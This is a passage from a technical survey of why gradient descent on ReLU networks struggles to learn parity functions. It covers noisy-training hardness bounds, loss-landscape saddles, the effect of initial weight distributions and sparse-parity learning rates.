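Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, whose kernels could change during training, on single polynomials of this kind. They used Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m, a larger set of CIFAR-like images. The time needed to reduce the mean squared error to 0.1 was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, whereas with a fixed kernel it would be proportional to 1/λ. An eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore made training about 100 times longer instead of 10,000 times. The initial kernel correctly predicted the order in which the networks learned the targets, but treating it as fixed would greatly overestimate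 how much longer the hard ones took.

The formula for λ is less accurate on simpler datasets such as handwritten digits and tabular data, whose distributions are further from Gaussian. When the data aren't Gaussian, the polynomials also overlap, so estimating a target's coefficients with simple correlations counts some of the target's weight more than once. Karkada and colleagues correct for this by making the polynomials orthogonal on the sampled images before measuring the coefficients.

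## Does training stay stuck after the first step?

A tiny first gradient does not prove that training fails, because training might drift towards weights where the gradient is large, such as those that turn a neuron into a majority vote. For a fixed parity target, two papers rule out this drift when training uses the correlation loss with noise in every step. Both show that such training is almost impossible to tell apart from a process whose weights change only at random.

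### The junk flow

In their paper on high-degree parities, Abbe and colleagues call the comparison process the junk flow. It starts from the same random weights as real training and has the same step size and noise level, but its labels are coin flips:

ψ₀ = θ₀, ψ_(t+1) = ψ_t − η(Γ_r(ψ_t) + Z_t),

where Γ_r is the population gradient on coin-flip labels. The bounds for families of targets rest on the same comparison. It is not specific to neural networks either. The version that Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 covers any algorithm that updates its memory by adding a bounded function of the data and some Gaussian noise.

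With a family, the two runs stay close because most targets in the family barely affect the gradient at any given weights. With one fixed target, the only thing left to average over is the random weights. The proof therefore has to keep track of how the weights of the junk flow are distributed at every step. The correlation loss makes this easy, because Γ_r is then zero everywhere. The junk flow just accumulates noise:

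ψ_t = θ₀ + ητ√t·H,

where H is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.001, a million steps typically move each weight by about 0.01.

### How the differences add up

The proof compares the two runs using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If the distance is 0.01, any outcome, including high accuracy, is at most one percentage point more likely under real training than under the junk flow.

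Let D_t be the distance after t steps. To bound D_(t+1), imagine a hybrid that takes the junk flow's weights ψ_t and makes one step with the true labels. Real training and the hybrid apply the same rule to weights whose distributions are D_t apart, and applying the same rule to both cannot increase the distance. The hybrid and the junk flow start the step from identical weights. Their next positions follow Gaussians with the same standard deviation, ητ, and with centres η‖Γ_f(ψ_t) − Γ_r(ψ_t)‖ apart, where Γ_f is the gradient on the target's labels. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two such Gaussians is at most half the gap between the centres divided by the standard deviation. The step size cancels, which leaves

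D_(t+1) ≤ D_t + E‖Γ_f(ψ_t) − Γ_r(ψ_t)‖/(2τ).

The average squared length is the gradient alignment GAL_f(ψ_t), so the average length on the right is at most √GAL_f(ψ_t). Since D₀ = 0, the distance after T steps is at most the sum of √GAL_f(ψ_t)/(2τ) over those steps.

The sum involves only the junk flow's weights. To reach a region with large gradients, real training would first have to separate from the junk flow, which is unlikely because the gradients along the junk flow are small.

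The junk flow itself has an average accuracy of exactly ½. Its output weights stay symmetric about zero and independent of the other weights, so its output on any input is equally likely to be positive or negative. This gives Theorem 6 of Abbe and colleagues. If the gradient alignment is at most ε at θ₀ + λH for every λ² up to Tη²τ², then

accuracy after T steps ≤ ½ + T√ε/(2τ).

The theorem holds for any ±1 target, any input distribution and any network whose output is a weighted sum of the neurons in its last hidden layer. The initial weights must be independent, symmetric about zero and at least partly Gaussian.

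The table applies the bound to the full parity, for a two-layer ReLU network with 300 neurons, Gaussian weights and no biases. The noise level is τ = 0.001 and the step size is η = 0.01.

| Inputs | Gradient alignment at the start | Steps before the bound reaches 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 600 |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 580,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.2 billion |

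At 30 inputs the bound is useless, although networks already fail on parities of that size in experiments. At 100 inputs it rules out success in any realistic training run. The bound is loose partly because it applies Pinsker's inequality at every step. With the tighter summation that Abbe and Boix-Adserà use for families, T√ε becomes √(Tε), and the 600 steps in the second row become 360,000.

### From the initial weights to the whole run

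Theorem 6 requires the gradient alignment to be small along the whole junk flow, but for Gaussian weights and ReLU neurons it is enough to check the value at the start. Adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian weight gives another Gaussian with a larger variance, so the junk flow's weights have the same distribution as the initial weights with each layer multiplied by a constant. Multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant only rescales the output and its derivatives. The gradient alignment therefore grows by at most a factor of 1 + Tη²τ²/σ_l² for each layer l, where σ_l² is the initial variance of that layer's weights. In the example with 100 inputs, a million steps raise it by about 4%.

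This part of the argument works for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. For deeper networks, the missing piece is a proof that parities have a tiny gradient alignment at the start, which Abbe and colleagues have only for two layers. Combining the two gives their Theorem 7. It covers every parity on at least d/2 inputs, including the full parity, and a two-layer ReLU network with hidden weights of variance 1/d, output weights of variance 1/m and biases of bounded variance. Suppose the width, the step size and the number of steps all grow more slowly than any exponential in d, and the noise level neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Then noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss reaches an accuracy of at most

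½ + exp(−cd)

for some constant c > 0 and large d.

The general guarantee for weights that are only partly Gaussian is much weaker, because it replaces √ε with the eighteenth root of the initial gradient alignment, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the gradients. The eighteenth root of 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ is 0.02, so with τ = 0.001 the bound guarantees nothing after even one step. The result still gives exponential hardness for large d, but it is of no practical use at 100 inputs.

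### A random walk that rarely meets a large gradient

Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result in a different way. Their version of noisy gradient descent adds the noise after multiplying the gradient by the step size, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ as the initial weights and biases. They measure progress by the average correlation loss F, which is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly.

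Their Theorem 2 requires at least 30 inputs and a parity whose size |S| is at least 72 ln(6mdσ) and at least 72 ln(5mdσ²(T + 1)). After T steps,

|F| < exp(−|S|/18),

except with probability at most (T + 2 + η√T/(2σ))·exp(−|S|/18).

To handle the rare weights at which the gradient is large, the proof defines an altered version of training that treats any gradient shorter than exp(−|S|/18) as zero. The real and altered versions differ at each step by an amount that is small compared with the noise, and the total variation distance between them over the whole run is at most η√T·exp(−|S|/18)/(2σ).

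The altered version is a Gaussian random walk until it reaches weights with a longer gradient. After t steps, the walk's position is Gaussian with variance (t + 1)σ² in every coordinate. The bound on threshold coefficients holds for Gaussian weights of any scale, so it applies at every step. The probability of meeting a longer gradient is at most exp(−|S|/18) at each position, and therefore at most (T + 1)exp(−|S|/18) over the whole run. The loss at the random walk's endpoint differs from zero by more than exp(−|S|/18) with probability at most exp(−|S|/18).

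With 300 neurons, σ = 1 and a million steps, the theorem applies to the full parity when there are at least about 2,100 inputs. At that size, the loss stays within about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ of zero, and the probability that this bound fails is below 10⁻⁴⁴.

### How the two results differ

Shoshani and Shamir's theorem covers parities over a much smaller fraction of the inputs. The minimum |S| it requires grows only with the logarithm of d, whereas Theorem 7 requires |S| to be at least d/2. With the same width, σ and number of steps, but a million inputs, their theorem applies to any parity over at least about 2,500 of them.

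However, their noise is very large. Each step adds as much randomness as the initialisation did, so after 99 steps the weights are typically ten times their original size. Theorem 7 allows noise far smaller than the initial weights, which is closer to ordinary training.

They also measure failure differently. A loss close to zero does not by itself imply poor accuracy, because a network that output 10⁻⁶⁰ times the parity would have the right sign on every input. The comparison with a random walk rules out this case, since the outputs at the end of the walk are equally likely to have either sign. Theorem 7 bounds the accuracy directly.

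### Other losses

The correlation loss simplifies proofs but is rare in practice, where the squared and hinge losses are more common. With either of these losses, even coin-flip labels move the weights in a definite direction, so the junk flow is no longer a simple random walk.

For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir can handle a single ReLU neuron. One neuron cannot compute a parity, but it can do slightly better than the constant zero. For even |S| of at least 4, they give weights with

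E[(N(x) − χ_S(x))²] ≤ 1 − 1/(8|S|²),

where N is a ReLU neuron multiplied by +1 or −1, depending on |S|. Without a bias, the average of ReLU(w·x)² is ½‖w‖², so a gradient step under this loss has the form

w_(t+1) = (1 − η)w_t + (a term that depends on the parity) + noise.

The first term shrinks the weights without favouring any direction, and the noise has no preferred direction either. As long as the parity term is tiny, the distribution of the weights stays nearly symmetric under rotations and the bound on threshold coefficients still applies. Their Theorem 5, which also allows a bias, shows that the average squared error stays above

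1 − (2 + T + η√T/σ)·exp(−|S|/18)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−|S|/18), if |S| exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of dσ. For the full parity on 600 inputs with η = σ = 0.1, a million steps lower the error by less than four billionths. The best weights they construct lower it by about 350 billionths, so training misses even the small improvement that one neuron can make.

In a wider network, the gradient of the squared loss for one neuron also depends on the other neurons' outputs. The distribution of the weights then no longer stays rotationally symmetric, and neither paper has a proof for this case.

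The hinge loss poses a similar obstacle. The step-by-step comparison with the junk flow works for any loss, but one must also show that the gradient alignment stays small along that flow. When the network's output is between −1 and 1, the gradients from the two possible labels cancel, as they do for the correlation loss. When the output is outside that range, coin-flip labels push it back towards the range on average. At initialisation, a Gaussian ReLU neuron with weights of variance 1/d has an output above 1 on about 16% of inputs, so its weights do move.

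Abbe and colleagues tested numerically whether this movement matters. They trained single ReLU neurons on random labels with the hinge loss for two and five steps, and found that the estimated gradient alignment with the full parity did not increase. This is expected if the hardness result also holds for the hinge loss, but results from single neurons trained for at most five steps are weak evidence about a wide network trained for thousands of steps.

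### Training without added noise

Both proofs also depend on the noise. Without it, two runs from the same starting weights would be deterministic, and even a tiny difference between their paths would make them perfectly distinguishable. The bound in Theorem 6 therefore goes to infinity as τ goes to zero, and neither paper covers exact gradient descent.

Shoshani and Shamir point out that the sampling noise in stochastic gradient descent breaks the rotational symmetry used in their proof, because the noise's size and direction depend on the current weights. Theorem 6 still extends to noisy stochastic gradient descent if the batches are large enough for each batch gradient to be close to the population gradient.

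For families of targets, the comparison with random labels can also work when the examples are not independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) applies it to examples from a random walk on the cube. Because the examples within a batch are correlated, the earlier calculation of how much the gradients differ gives no useful bound, and the proof needs a new calculation.

### Are bad local minima to blame?

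Bad local minima, a common explanation for failed training, cannot explain the failure on parities under the correlation loss. A bad local minimum is a point where the loss is higher than it could be but every small change makes it worse. The correlation loss is proportional to the output weights, so if its gradient is zero, the loss itself must be zero, and training cannot get stuck at a partly correct solution.

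For the squared loss, the most relevant evidence comes from a different kind of model, the tree tensor network, which combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results, and so on up a tree. Each input bit is a vector, (1, 0) for 0 and (0, 1) for 1, and each node computes a function that is linear in each of its inputs separately. A node that computes the parity of two bits needs eight weights, and d − 1 such nodes compute the parity of d bits. Because these networks can represent every parity, the statistical-query bound applies, and no efficient gradient method of limited precision can learn the whole family of parities.

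Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum of the average squared loss whose weights have minimum norm is a global minimum. Weights have minimum norm when no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares. Bad local minima are therefore not why training fails, at least for weights of minimum norm. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, preserves this property, and adding a penalty on large weights drives the network towards it exponentially fast.

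The condition is necessary. Furman and colleagues construct a small network with a bad local minimum at weights whose squares sum to 14, although weights whose squares sum to 8 compute the same function. Even from such a point, a path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, but the loss may stay constant for a long stretch at the start.

### The saddle at a half-learned parity

Saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions, can also slow training. Furman and colleagues analyse one for the parity of d bits, where d is a power of two. Every weight in the network is ½, and for every input the network outputs ½ for "even" and ½ for "odd", so it classifies no better than chance. They describe the parity as halfway learned because the correct output is the sum of two equally large parts, a constant and a part that changes sign with the parity, and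 the network produces the constant part.

To gain any correlation with the missing part, the root and all d/2 leaves of the tree must change together. If even one of them keeps its uniform weights, its contribution averages the parity to zero. The improvement is therefore a product of at least d/2 + 1 small changes, and close to the saddle θ₀

L(θ) ≥ L(θ₀) − C‖θ − θ₀‖^(d/2+1)

for some constant C. In their terms, the saddle has order at least d/2. Numerical checks with 4 and 8 inputs suggest that the true order is d − 2.

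With 32 inputs the exponent is at least 17, so at a distance of 0.1 from the saddle, the loss can be at most 10⁻¹⁷C lower than at the saddle. This flatness also slows training. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls with the square of the distance and gradient flow moves away exponentially fast. If the loss falls by s² at distance s, gradient flow takes about one unit of time to go from s = 0.1 to s = 1. If the loss falls by s¹⁷, it takes about 4 × 10¹² units.

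Furman and colleagues suggest that saddles like this one make hard targets difficult to learn, but they do not prove that training from random weights comes near it. They also point out that a flat saddle may not keep training stuck when the gradients are noisy, because noise can push the weights downhill if downhill directions are not too rare.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that bad local minima do exist for two-layer ReLU networks trained on the outputs of another network of the same form, with Gaussian inputs. Stochastic gradient descent can converge to these minima even when it uses each example only once. Adding neurons makes the global minima easier to reach. The targets are sums of ReLU neurons, which correlate well with random ReLU neurons, so a large initial alignment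 does not guarantee that training will avoid bad minima later.

Flat saddles also occur with easy targets. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) shows that a ReLU network learning a linear function has a continuous range of saddles with no downward curvature. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), where the target is also a sum of two ReLU neurons, training from small weights first aligns the neurons with the direction midway between the target's two. Training must then escape a saddle before the neurons can separate, but this takes only logarithmic time. The existence of a saddle is therefore weak evidence that a target is hard. The difficulty depends on whether training comes close to the saddle and how quickly the loss falls as it leaves.

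The connection between the size of a parity and the flatness of the loss does carry over. In the tree network, as in the calculation for Gaussian ReLU neurons, any term that leaves out one of the parity's inputs averages to zero.

In the proven failure of ReLU networks, however, Gaussian initial weights usually start in a vast region where the gradient is exponentially small but not zero, rather than at a saddle. Noise can push weights off a saddle or out of a shallow minimum, and a fresh start can avoid both. Neither helps here, because adding noise or drawing new weights almost always puts them somewhere else in the same region.

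## Does it matter which random distribution the weights are drawn from?

For the full parity, the distribution determines whether training succeeds. In their paper on high-degree parities, Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn this target in polynomial time if its hidden weights start at +1 or −1. With Gaussian weights, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss does no better than guessing. The symmetry argument cannot explain this difference because it gives no useful bound for the full parity.

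### Neurons that count disagreements

Suppose every entry of w is +1 or −1. Then w_i x_i is +1 if the weight and the input have the same sign, and −1 if they differ. If they differ in k places, w·x equals d − 2k and the product of all the terms w_i x_i is (−1)^k. It follows that

x₁x₂⋯x_d = (w₁w₂⋯w_d) · (−1)^((d − w·x)/2).

The factor w₁w₂⋯w_d is a sign that stays the same for every input. Apart from that sign, the full parity depends only on w·x, which the neuron already computes. For example, let w = (1, −1, 1) and x = (1, 1, −1). They differ in k = 2 places, so w·x = −1 and (−1)^k = 1. The product of the weights is −1, so the parity is −1, which equals the product of the inputs.

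With Gaussian weights, different inputs almost always give different values of w·x, so in principle w·x still determines the parity. But as w·x increases, the parity switches between +1 and −1 in no regular order, so a simple activation cannot reproduce it.

The difference shows up in the threshold coefficient that controls the first gradient. For odd d, every vector of +1s and −1s has the same squared coefficient on the full parity as a majority vote:

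c(w)² = (C(d − 1, (d − 1)/2)/2^d)².

For large d this is close to 1/(2πd). The table compares it with the mean square for Gaussian weights.

| Inputs d | ±1 weights | Gaussian weights (mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0219 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.0352 | 0.00365 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.0244 | 0.00071 | 34 |
| 15 | 0.0110 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,000 |
| 31 | 0.0052 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million |

In the network with 30 inputs, 300 neurons and no biases, the gradient alignment rises from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.056 when each hidden weight is drawn from the two values +1/√30 and −1/√30 instead of from a Gaussian.

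### Learning in one step

The simplest success theorem of Abbe and colleagues uses the correlation loss and trains only the output weights, which start at zero. Let Δ be the correlation between a neuron's output and the full parity, leaving out the neuron's fixed sign:

Δ = E[(−1)^((d − s)/2) σ(s + b)],

where s is the sum of d random signs. One gradient step sets the output weight of neuron j to ηΔ times the product of that neuron's weights.

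To see why the trained network is right, multiply its output by the correct label. The neuron's fixed sign now appears twice and cancels, so neuron j contributes

ηΔ · (−1)^((d − w_j·x)/2) σ(w_j·x + b).

For a fixed input x and random weights, the sum w_j·x has the same distribution as s, so each neuron's average contribution is ηΔ², which is positive for every input. The contributions of different neurons are independent, and the chance that their total is negative falls exponentially with the number of neurons m. Once that chance is well below 2^−d, the network almost certainly classifies all 2^d inputs correctly.

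This takes a width of order dR²/Δ², where R is the largest value a neuron can output. For the ReLU, Abbe and colleagues set the biases to 0 if d is even and −1 if d is odd, because a ReLU without a bias is uncorrelated with any parity of odd size three or more. Then Δ² is of order 1/d and R is d + 1, so order d⁴ neurons are enough. A ReLU clipped at 5 has R = 5 and a similar Δ, so it needs only order d² neurons.

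The d⁴ requirement is probably an overestimate. The proof allows for neurons that output as much as d, but w·x is typically only about √d. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the typical size into account, lowers the requirement to order d³. This fits an experiment in which Abbe and colleagues trained only the output layer of networks with d² neurons, and reached perfect accuracy with clipped neurons but not with ordinary ReLU neurons. They suggest that d³ or d^3.5 may be enough.

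The result tolerates gradient noise of order 1/d² for the ReLU and 1/d for the clipped ReLU, so it does not rely on implausibly precise gradients. The impossibility theorem for Gaussian weights covers the same noise levels. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent with any batch size. It requires order d⁷ steps with ReLU neurons and d³ with clipped ones.

For the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues prove a more realistic version in which both layers train. With order d⁴ ReLU neurons, some choice of output weights already classifies every input correctly by a clear margin at initialisation. They combine this with a lemma by Nachum and Yehudayoff, which is similar to the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier, and shows that at most order d³ updates change the network. The inputs can follow any distribution on the cube, but the step size must be at most of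 order d^(−3.5).

### Parities that omit a few inputs

If the target omits a of the inputs, w·x still includes them. Flipping one omitted input moves w·x by 2, which reverses the parity that a neuron would compute from the sum, though the target stays the same. When we average over the omitted inputs, neighbouring binomial coefficients appear with opposite signs and nearly cancel.

With 50 inputs and the biases that Abbe and colleagues chose for each case, a ReLU neuron's correlation is 0.057 with the full parity but only 0.0023 with a parity that omits one input. For a parity that omits a constant number a of the d inputs, their theorem requires on the order of d^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉) ReLU neurons, where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. This gives d⁶ for one or two omitted inputs and d⁸ for three or four. They expect, but have not proved, that the exponent is lower by two for clipped neurons.

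The proof gives each neuron a bias of either a + 2 or a + 2.1, because with a single fixed bias the correlation could happen to be close to zero. The correlation changes linearly between these two biases at a known rate, so it cannot be close to zero at both. Abbe and colleagues expect that most ordinary random biases would also work.

### Adding Gaussian noise to the weights

Abbe and colleagues also study weight distributions between Rademacher and Gaussian. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to weights of +1 or −1, then rescale all the weights by a common factor. At σ = 0 the weights are Rademacher, and as σ grows they become nearly Gaussian.

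The hinge-loss theorem still holds if σ is at most C/d. The proof takes C to be at most 1/72, so with 50 inputs σ can be no larger than about 0.0003. This limit is so small because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the noise shifts every neuron's output in the harmful direction.

At the other end, learning fails if σ is above some constant σ₀ (their Theorem 8). This theorem covers the full parity and a two-layer ReLU network without biases, and has the same conclusion as their theorem for Gaussian weights. It gives no value for σ₀, but the estimates in its proof require the noise to be several times larger than the ±1 part.

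The range between C/d and σ₀ was open in 2024 and appears to be open still. A direct calculation of the threshold coefficient shows how the initial signal behaves there. The sign of a number t can be written as

sign(t) = (2/π) ∫ sin(ωt)/ω dω, with ω running from 0 to infinity.

Averaging sin(ω w·x) against the full parity gives, up to sign, the product of the d sines sin(ωw_i). For odd d, the size of the coefficient is therefore

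|c(w)| = (1/π) |∫ sin(ωw₁) sin(ωw₂)⋯sin(ωw_d)/ω dω|.

A product of many sines is tiny unless almost all of them are close to +1 or −1. If every weight is ±1, this happens at ω = π/2, where all the sines reach ±1 together. Averaging over the Gaussian noise multiplies each sine by exp(−σ²ω²/2). At ω = π/2 the whole product therefore shrinks by a factor of

exp(−π²σ²d/8).

The table shows how much of the coefficient remains on average for fixed ±1 parts, as a share of its value without noise.

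| Noise σ | 51 inputs | 101 inputs | 201 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1.1% | 0.009% |

For any fixed σ, the average decays exponentially as d grows, but if σ shrinks like √(log d/d), the average decays only polynomially. So a usable signal remains well beyond the proven limit of C/d. With 1,000 inputs, the factor exp(−π²σ²d/8) stays above 1/1,000 until σ reaches about 0.075.

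This calculation does not settle the question, because a noticeable first gradient does not guarantee that training succeeds. A tiny average does not prove failure either, since many large coefficients of opposite sign can cancel in the average.

### Experiments with perturbed weights

For most of their experiments, Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons on the full parity of 50 inputs. They used stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss with batches of 64, trained every layer and repeated each run with seven random seeds. They also rescaled the weights so that the variance entering each neuron was the same for every initialisation, which rules out the overall size of the weights as an explanation for the results.

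Test accuracy fell as σ increased, whether each batch was new or came from a fixed dataset. The network still learned something at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, which are hundreds of times the noise level the theorem allows. But with 100, 150 or 200 inputs, the same noise levels prevented learning. The table of coefficients fits this pattern, although it describes only single neurons before training.

Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform noise made little difference. With 50 inputs, the three-hidden-layer network learned when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and failed when it was 1. The results also do not seem to depend on the loss or the depth, since a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons behaved similarly when trained on the squared loss.

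Abbe and colleagues also included perturbed weights when they estimated gradient alignment for a single neuron under the hinge loss, with up to 40 inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the alignment fell like an inverse polynomial for ±1 weights. It seemed to fall faster for Gaussian weights and for perturbed weights with σ = 0.8 and 0.99. The trend was unclear at σ = 0.1 and 0.3. At least for σ = 0.1, 40 inputs are too few to show the decay, because the average threshold coefficient is still more than three quarters of its value without noise.

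### Zeros and unequal whole numbers

Discrete initial weights are not enough for the network to learn the full parity. Abbe and colleagues tried setting a half, a third or a fifth of the ±1 weights to zero, and also tried drawing each weight from −2, −1, 1 and 2. The network failed in every case.

A neuron with even one zero weight ignores the corresponding input, so its correlation with the full parity is exactly zero. If a fifth of the weights are zero, the chance that a neuron uses all 50 inputs is about one in 70,000, so a first layer of 512 neurons almost certainly contains no such neuron. A neuron with exactly one zero weight can still receive a useful gradient for that weight, but the expected number of these neurons in the whole layer is only about 0.09.

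With weights of ±1 and ±2, the neuron uses every input, but its weighted sum w·x doesn't determine the total number of disagreements. Let k be the number of disagreements among the inputs with weights ±1, and j the number among those with weights ±2. The sum determines k + 2j, and therefore whether k is even or odd, but not whether j is. The full parity depends on both. In the formula for |c(w)|, the sines for the two groups cannot all reach ±1 at the same frequency. If each group contains half of the weights, the product of sines never exceeds 0.88^d, which is about 0.001 for 50 inputs.

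Weights of different sizes also keep the signal if they are all odd multiples of one number. For example, if the weights are ±1 and ±3, all the sines still reach ±1 at ω = π/2, and the remainder of w·x after division by 4 determines the full parity up to a fixed sign. The threshold coefficient then shrinks only polynomially. But a continuous distribution almost never produces weights related in this way.

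Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that the coefficient is exponentially small for every weight vector that is not close to certain structured vectors, such as the vector of all ones. If they are right, their approach might extend to training in which the weight distribution does not stay spherically symmetric.

### Why partly zero weights worked in an earlier proof

The failure of sparse weights seems to conflict with the weak-learning proof of Abbe and Boix-Adserà, which allows some weights to start at zero. They note that networks initialised this way can learn even the full parity.

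The two results agree because the proof chooses p, the probability that a weight is nonzero, to suit the target, with p = k/d for a parity of k of the d inputs. For the full parity, p = 1, so no weights are zero and the distribution is ordinary Rademacher. For a parity that omits one of 50 inputs, p = 0.98 and a neuron has one zero weight on average. About one neuron in 135 has its only zero on the omitted input, so that input doesn't interfere with it. In the experiments, by contrast, a fixed share of the weights was zero and the target used every input.

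Shoshani and Shamir point out that the weak-learning proof does not contradict their own hardness theorem, because the proof relies on a bump-shaped activation and whole-number weights. For the full parity, the weights matter more than the activation. Abbe and colleagues achieve perfect accuracy with ±1 weights and an ordinary ReLU, the same activation as in the hardness theorems for Gaussian weights.

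### Standard initialisations

In practice, initial weights usually come from a Gaussian or uniform distribution. The bound by Shoshani and Shamir covers any spherically symmetric distribution, but independent uniform weights are not spherically symmetric. For the threshold coefficient, the sine formula also applies to weights drawn uniformly from an interval centred at zero. With these weights, the mean squared coefficient on the full parity is multiplied by about 0.61 for each additional input, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian weights, so the signal is still exponentially small. However, the existing proofs about later training steps need at least part of the initial weights to be Gaussian.

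A proof can also depend on the distribution for reasons unrelated to parities. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that must find a hidden direction, and its guarantee covers output weights with random signs and similar magnitudes. The guarantee excludes independent Gaussian output weights because some can be arbitrarily small compared with the hidden weights. This limits the proof but does not show that Gaussian weights fail on the task.

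Switching to ±1 weights would help with very few other targets. Parities of about half the inputs remain hard because the bound based on G-alignment applies to every symmetric weight distribution. For sparse parities, the difficulty is finding the relevant inputs, and ±1 weights don't help with that. When Abbe and colleagues trained networks on parities of three and five out of 50 inputs, they found no significant difference between ±1, perturbed and Gaussian weights.

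## When is a small initial signal enough to learn from?

A parity of a fixed number k of inputs gives an untrained network a weak signal, but it shrinks only polynomially as the total number of inputs d grows. Gradient training can learn such a target after a long wait, whose length depends on how fast the signal grows once the weights start to move.

### The Fourier gap

Apart from the output weight, the gradient entry for an input in S under the correlation loss is a threshold coefficient on the other k − 1 inputs in S. The entry for any other input is a coefficient on k + 1 inputs. Coefficients of lower degree are usually larger, so the inputs in S tend to have larger gradient entries. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call this difference a Fourier gap.

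For a neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, if d is odd and k is even, the coefficient for a relevant input is exactly (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as that for an irrelevant input. With a parity of 4 out of 101 inputs, the coefficients are 0.00040 and 0.000012, a ratio of 32, so one accurate gradient would be enough to identify S. If k is odd instead, both coefficients are zero without a bias, but a suitable bias makes them nonzero.

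The same step moves the relevant weights in a useful way. For weights of ±1, the coefficient on a set T is the majority function's coefficient multiplied by the product of the neuron's weights in T. If i is relevant, the product of the weights in S without i equals w_i times the product of all k relevant weights, and the latter product is the same for every relevant input. A gradient step therefore enlarges all k relevant weights or shrinks them all. In the roughly half of neurons where they grow, the relevant inputs make up an increasing share of w·x, so the neuron turns into a majority vote over S and its signal grows. Accuracy stays on a plateau for most of this time, which is why Barak and colleagues call this hidden progress.

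Sampling error determines how many examples this takes. On one example, the gradient entry is +1, −1 or 0 times the output weight, with a standard deviation of 0.71 when that weight is 1. Averaging over about three million examples reduces the error to 0.0004, and separating all 101 inputs reliably takes ten or twenty times as many. In general, the coefficient of degree k − 1 is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples grows like d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors.

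Identifying S from one gradient is easier than proving that a whole training run succeeds. Barak and colleagues' guarantee for ReLU networks trained on the hinge loss requires order d^(k+1) examples and ±1 weights. For Gaussian weights, they have only experiments.

### Sign-based updates

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, bring the cost of the whole run down to order d^(k−1). Their two-layer network starts from ±1 weights, keeps its output weights fixed at ±1 and uses the activation σ(z) = z^k. Up to sign, the gradient entry for input i is then the average of

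k(w·x)^(k−1) χ_S(x) x_i.

At initialisation, this average has magnitude k! for a relevant input and is exactly zero for an irrelevant one. It is zero for an irrelevant input because χ_S(x)x_i is a product of k + 1 different inputs, and the power has only k − 1 factors.

The training rule ignores gradient entries smaller than 0.1·k! and uses only the signs of the rest, moving each corresponding weight by the same fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. In half of the neurons, the two effects balance for the relevant weights, which stay at ±1, while the irrelevant weights only decay. In the other half, all the weights shrink. After order log d steps, the neurons that remain respond almost only to the inputs in S.

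These neurons together compute the parity if all 2^k sign patterns are about equally common. With k = 2, the four patterns contribute

2(x₁ + x₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)² = 8x₁x₂.

The number of neurons this takes is exponential in k but does not grow with d, apart from logarithmic factors.

The rule works only if the batch is large enough for the signs to be right. A gradient entry computed from one example has a standard deviation of order d^((k−1)/2), so the batch size must be of order d^(k−1), with a large constant factor. For k = 3 and d = 100, the relevant entries are 6, the threshold is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 518. Even a batch of 10 million examples, a thousand times d², leaves a standard error of 0.16.

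Each example contributes d gradient entries per neuron, so the whole run uses on the order of d^k statistical queries. This matches the lower bound for parities of k inputs, up to logarithmic factors. However, the designer must know k to choose the activation z^k. Kou and colleagues prove a comparable result in which the output weights are trained at a lower rate rather than kept fixed.

### One hidden direction

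The waiting time is easiest to derive for targets that depend on a single direction of the input. Suppose the input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target is f(x) = g(v·x), where v is an unknown unit vector and g is a fixed function of one variable.

Hermite polynomials now replace parities. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent of g is the lowest degree p ≥ 1 at which the Hermite coefficient E[g(z)He_p(z)] is nonzero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for He₃. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the exponent in 2021 to predict how many examples stochastic gradient descent needs.

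Let w be a neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let α = w·v be its overlap with the hidden direction v. For a random w in d dimensions, α² averages 1/d, so |α| starts at about d^(−1/2), which is 0.01 when d = 10,000.

The values v·x and w·x are standard Gaussians with correlation α. For two such variables, the average product of He_i of one and He_j of the other is zero if i ≠ j and i!·α^i if i = j. The correlation between the target and the neuron is therefore

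c_p α^p + c_(p+1) α^(p+1) + …,

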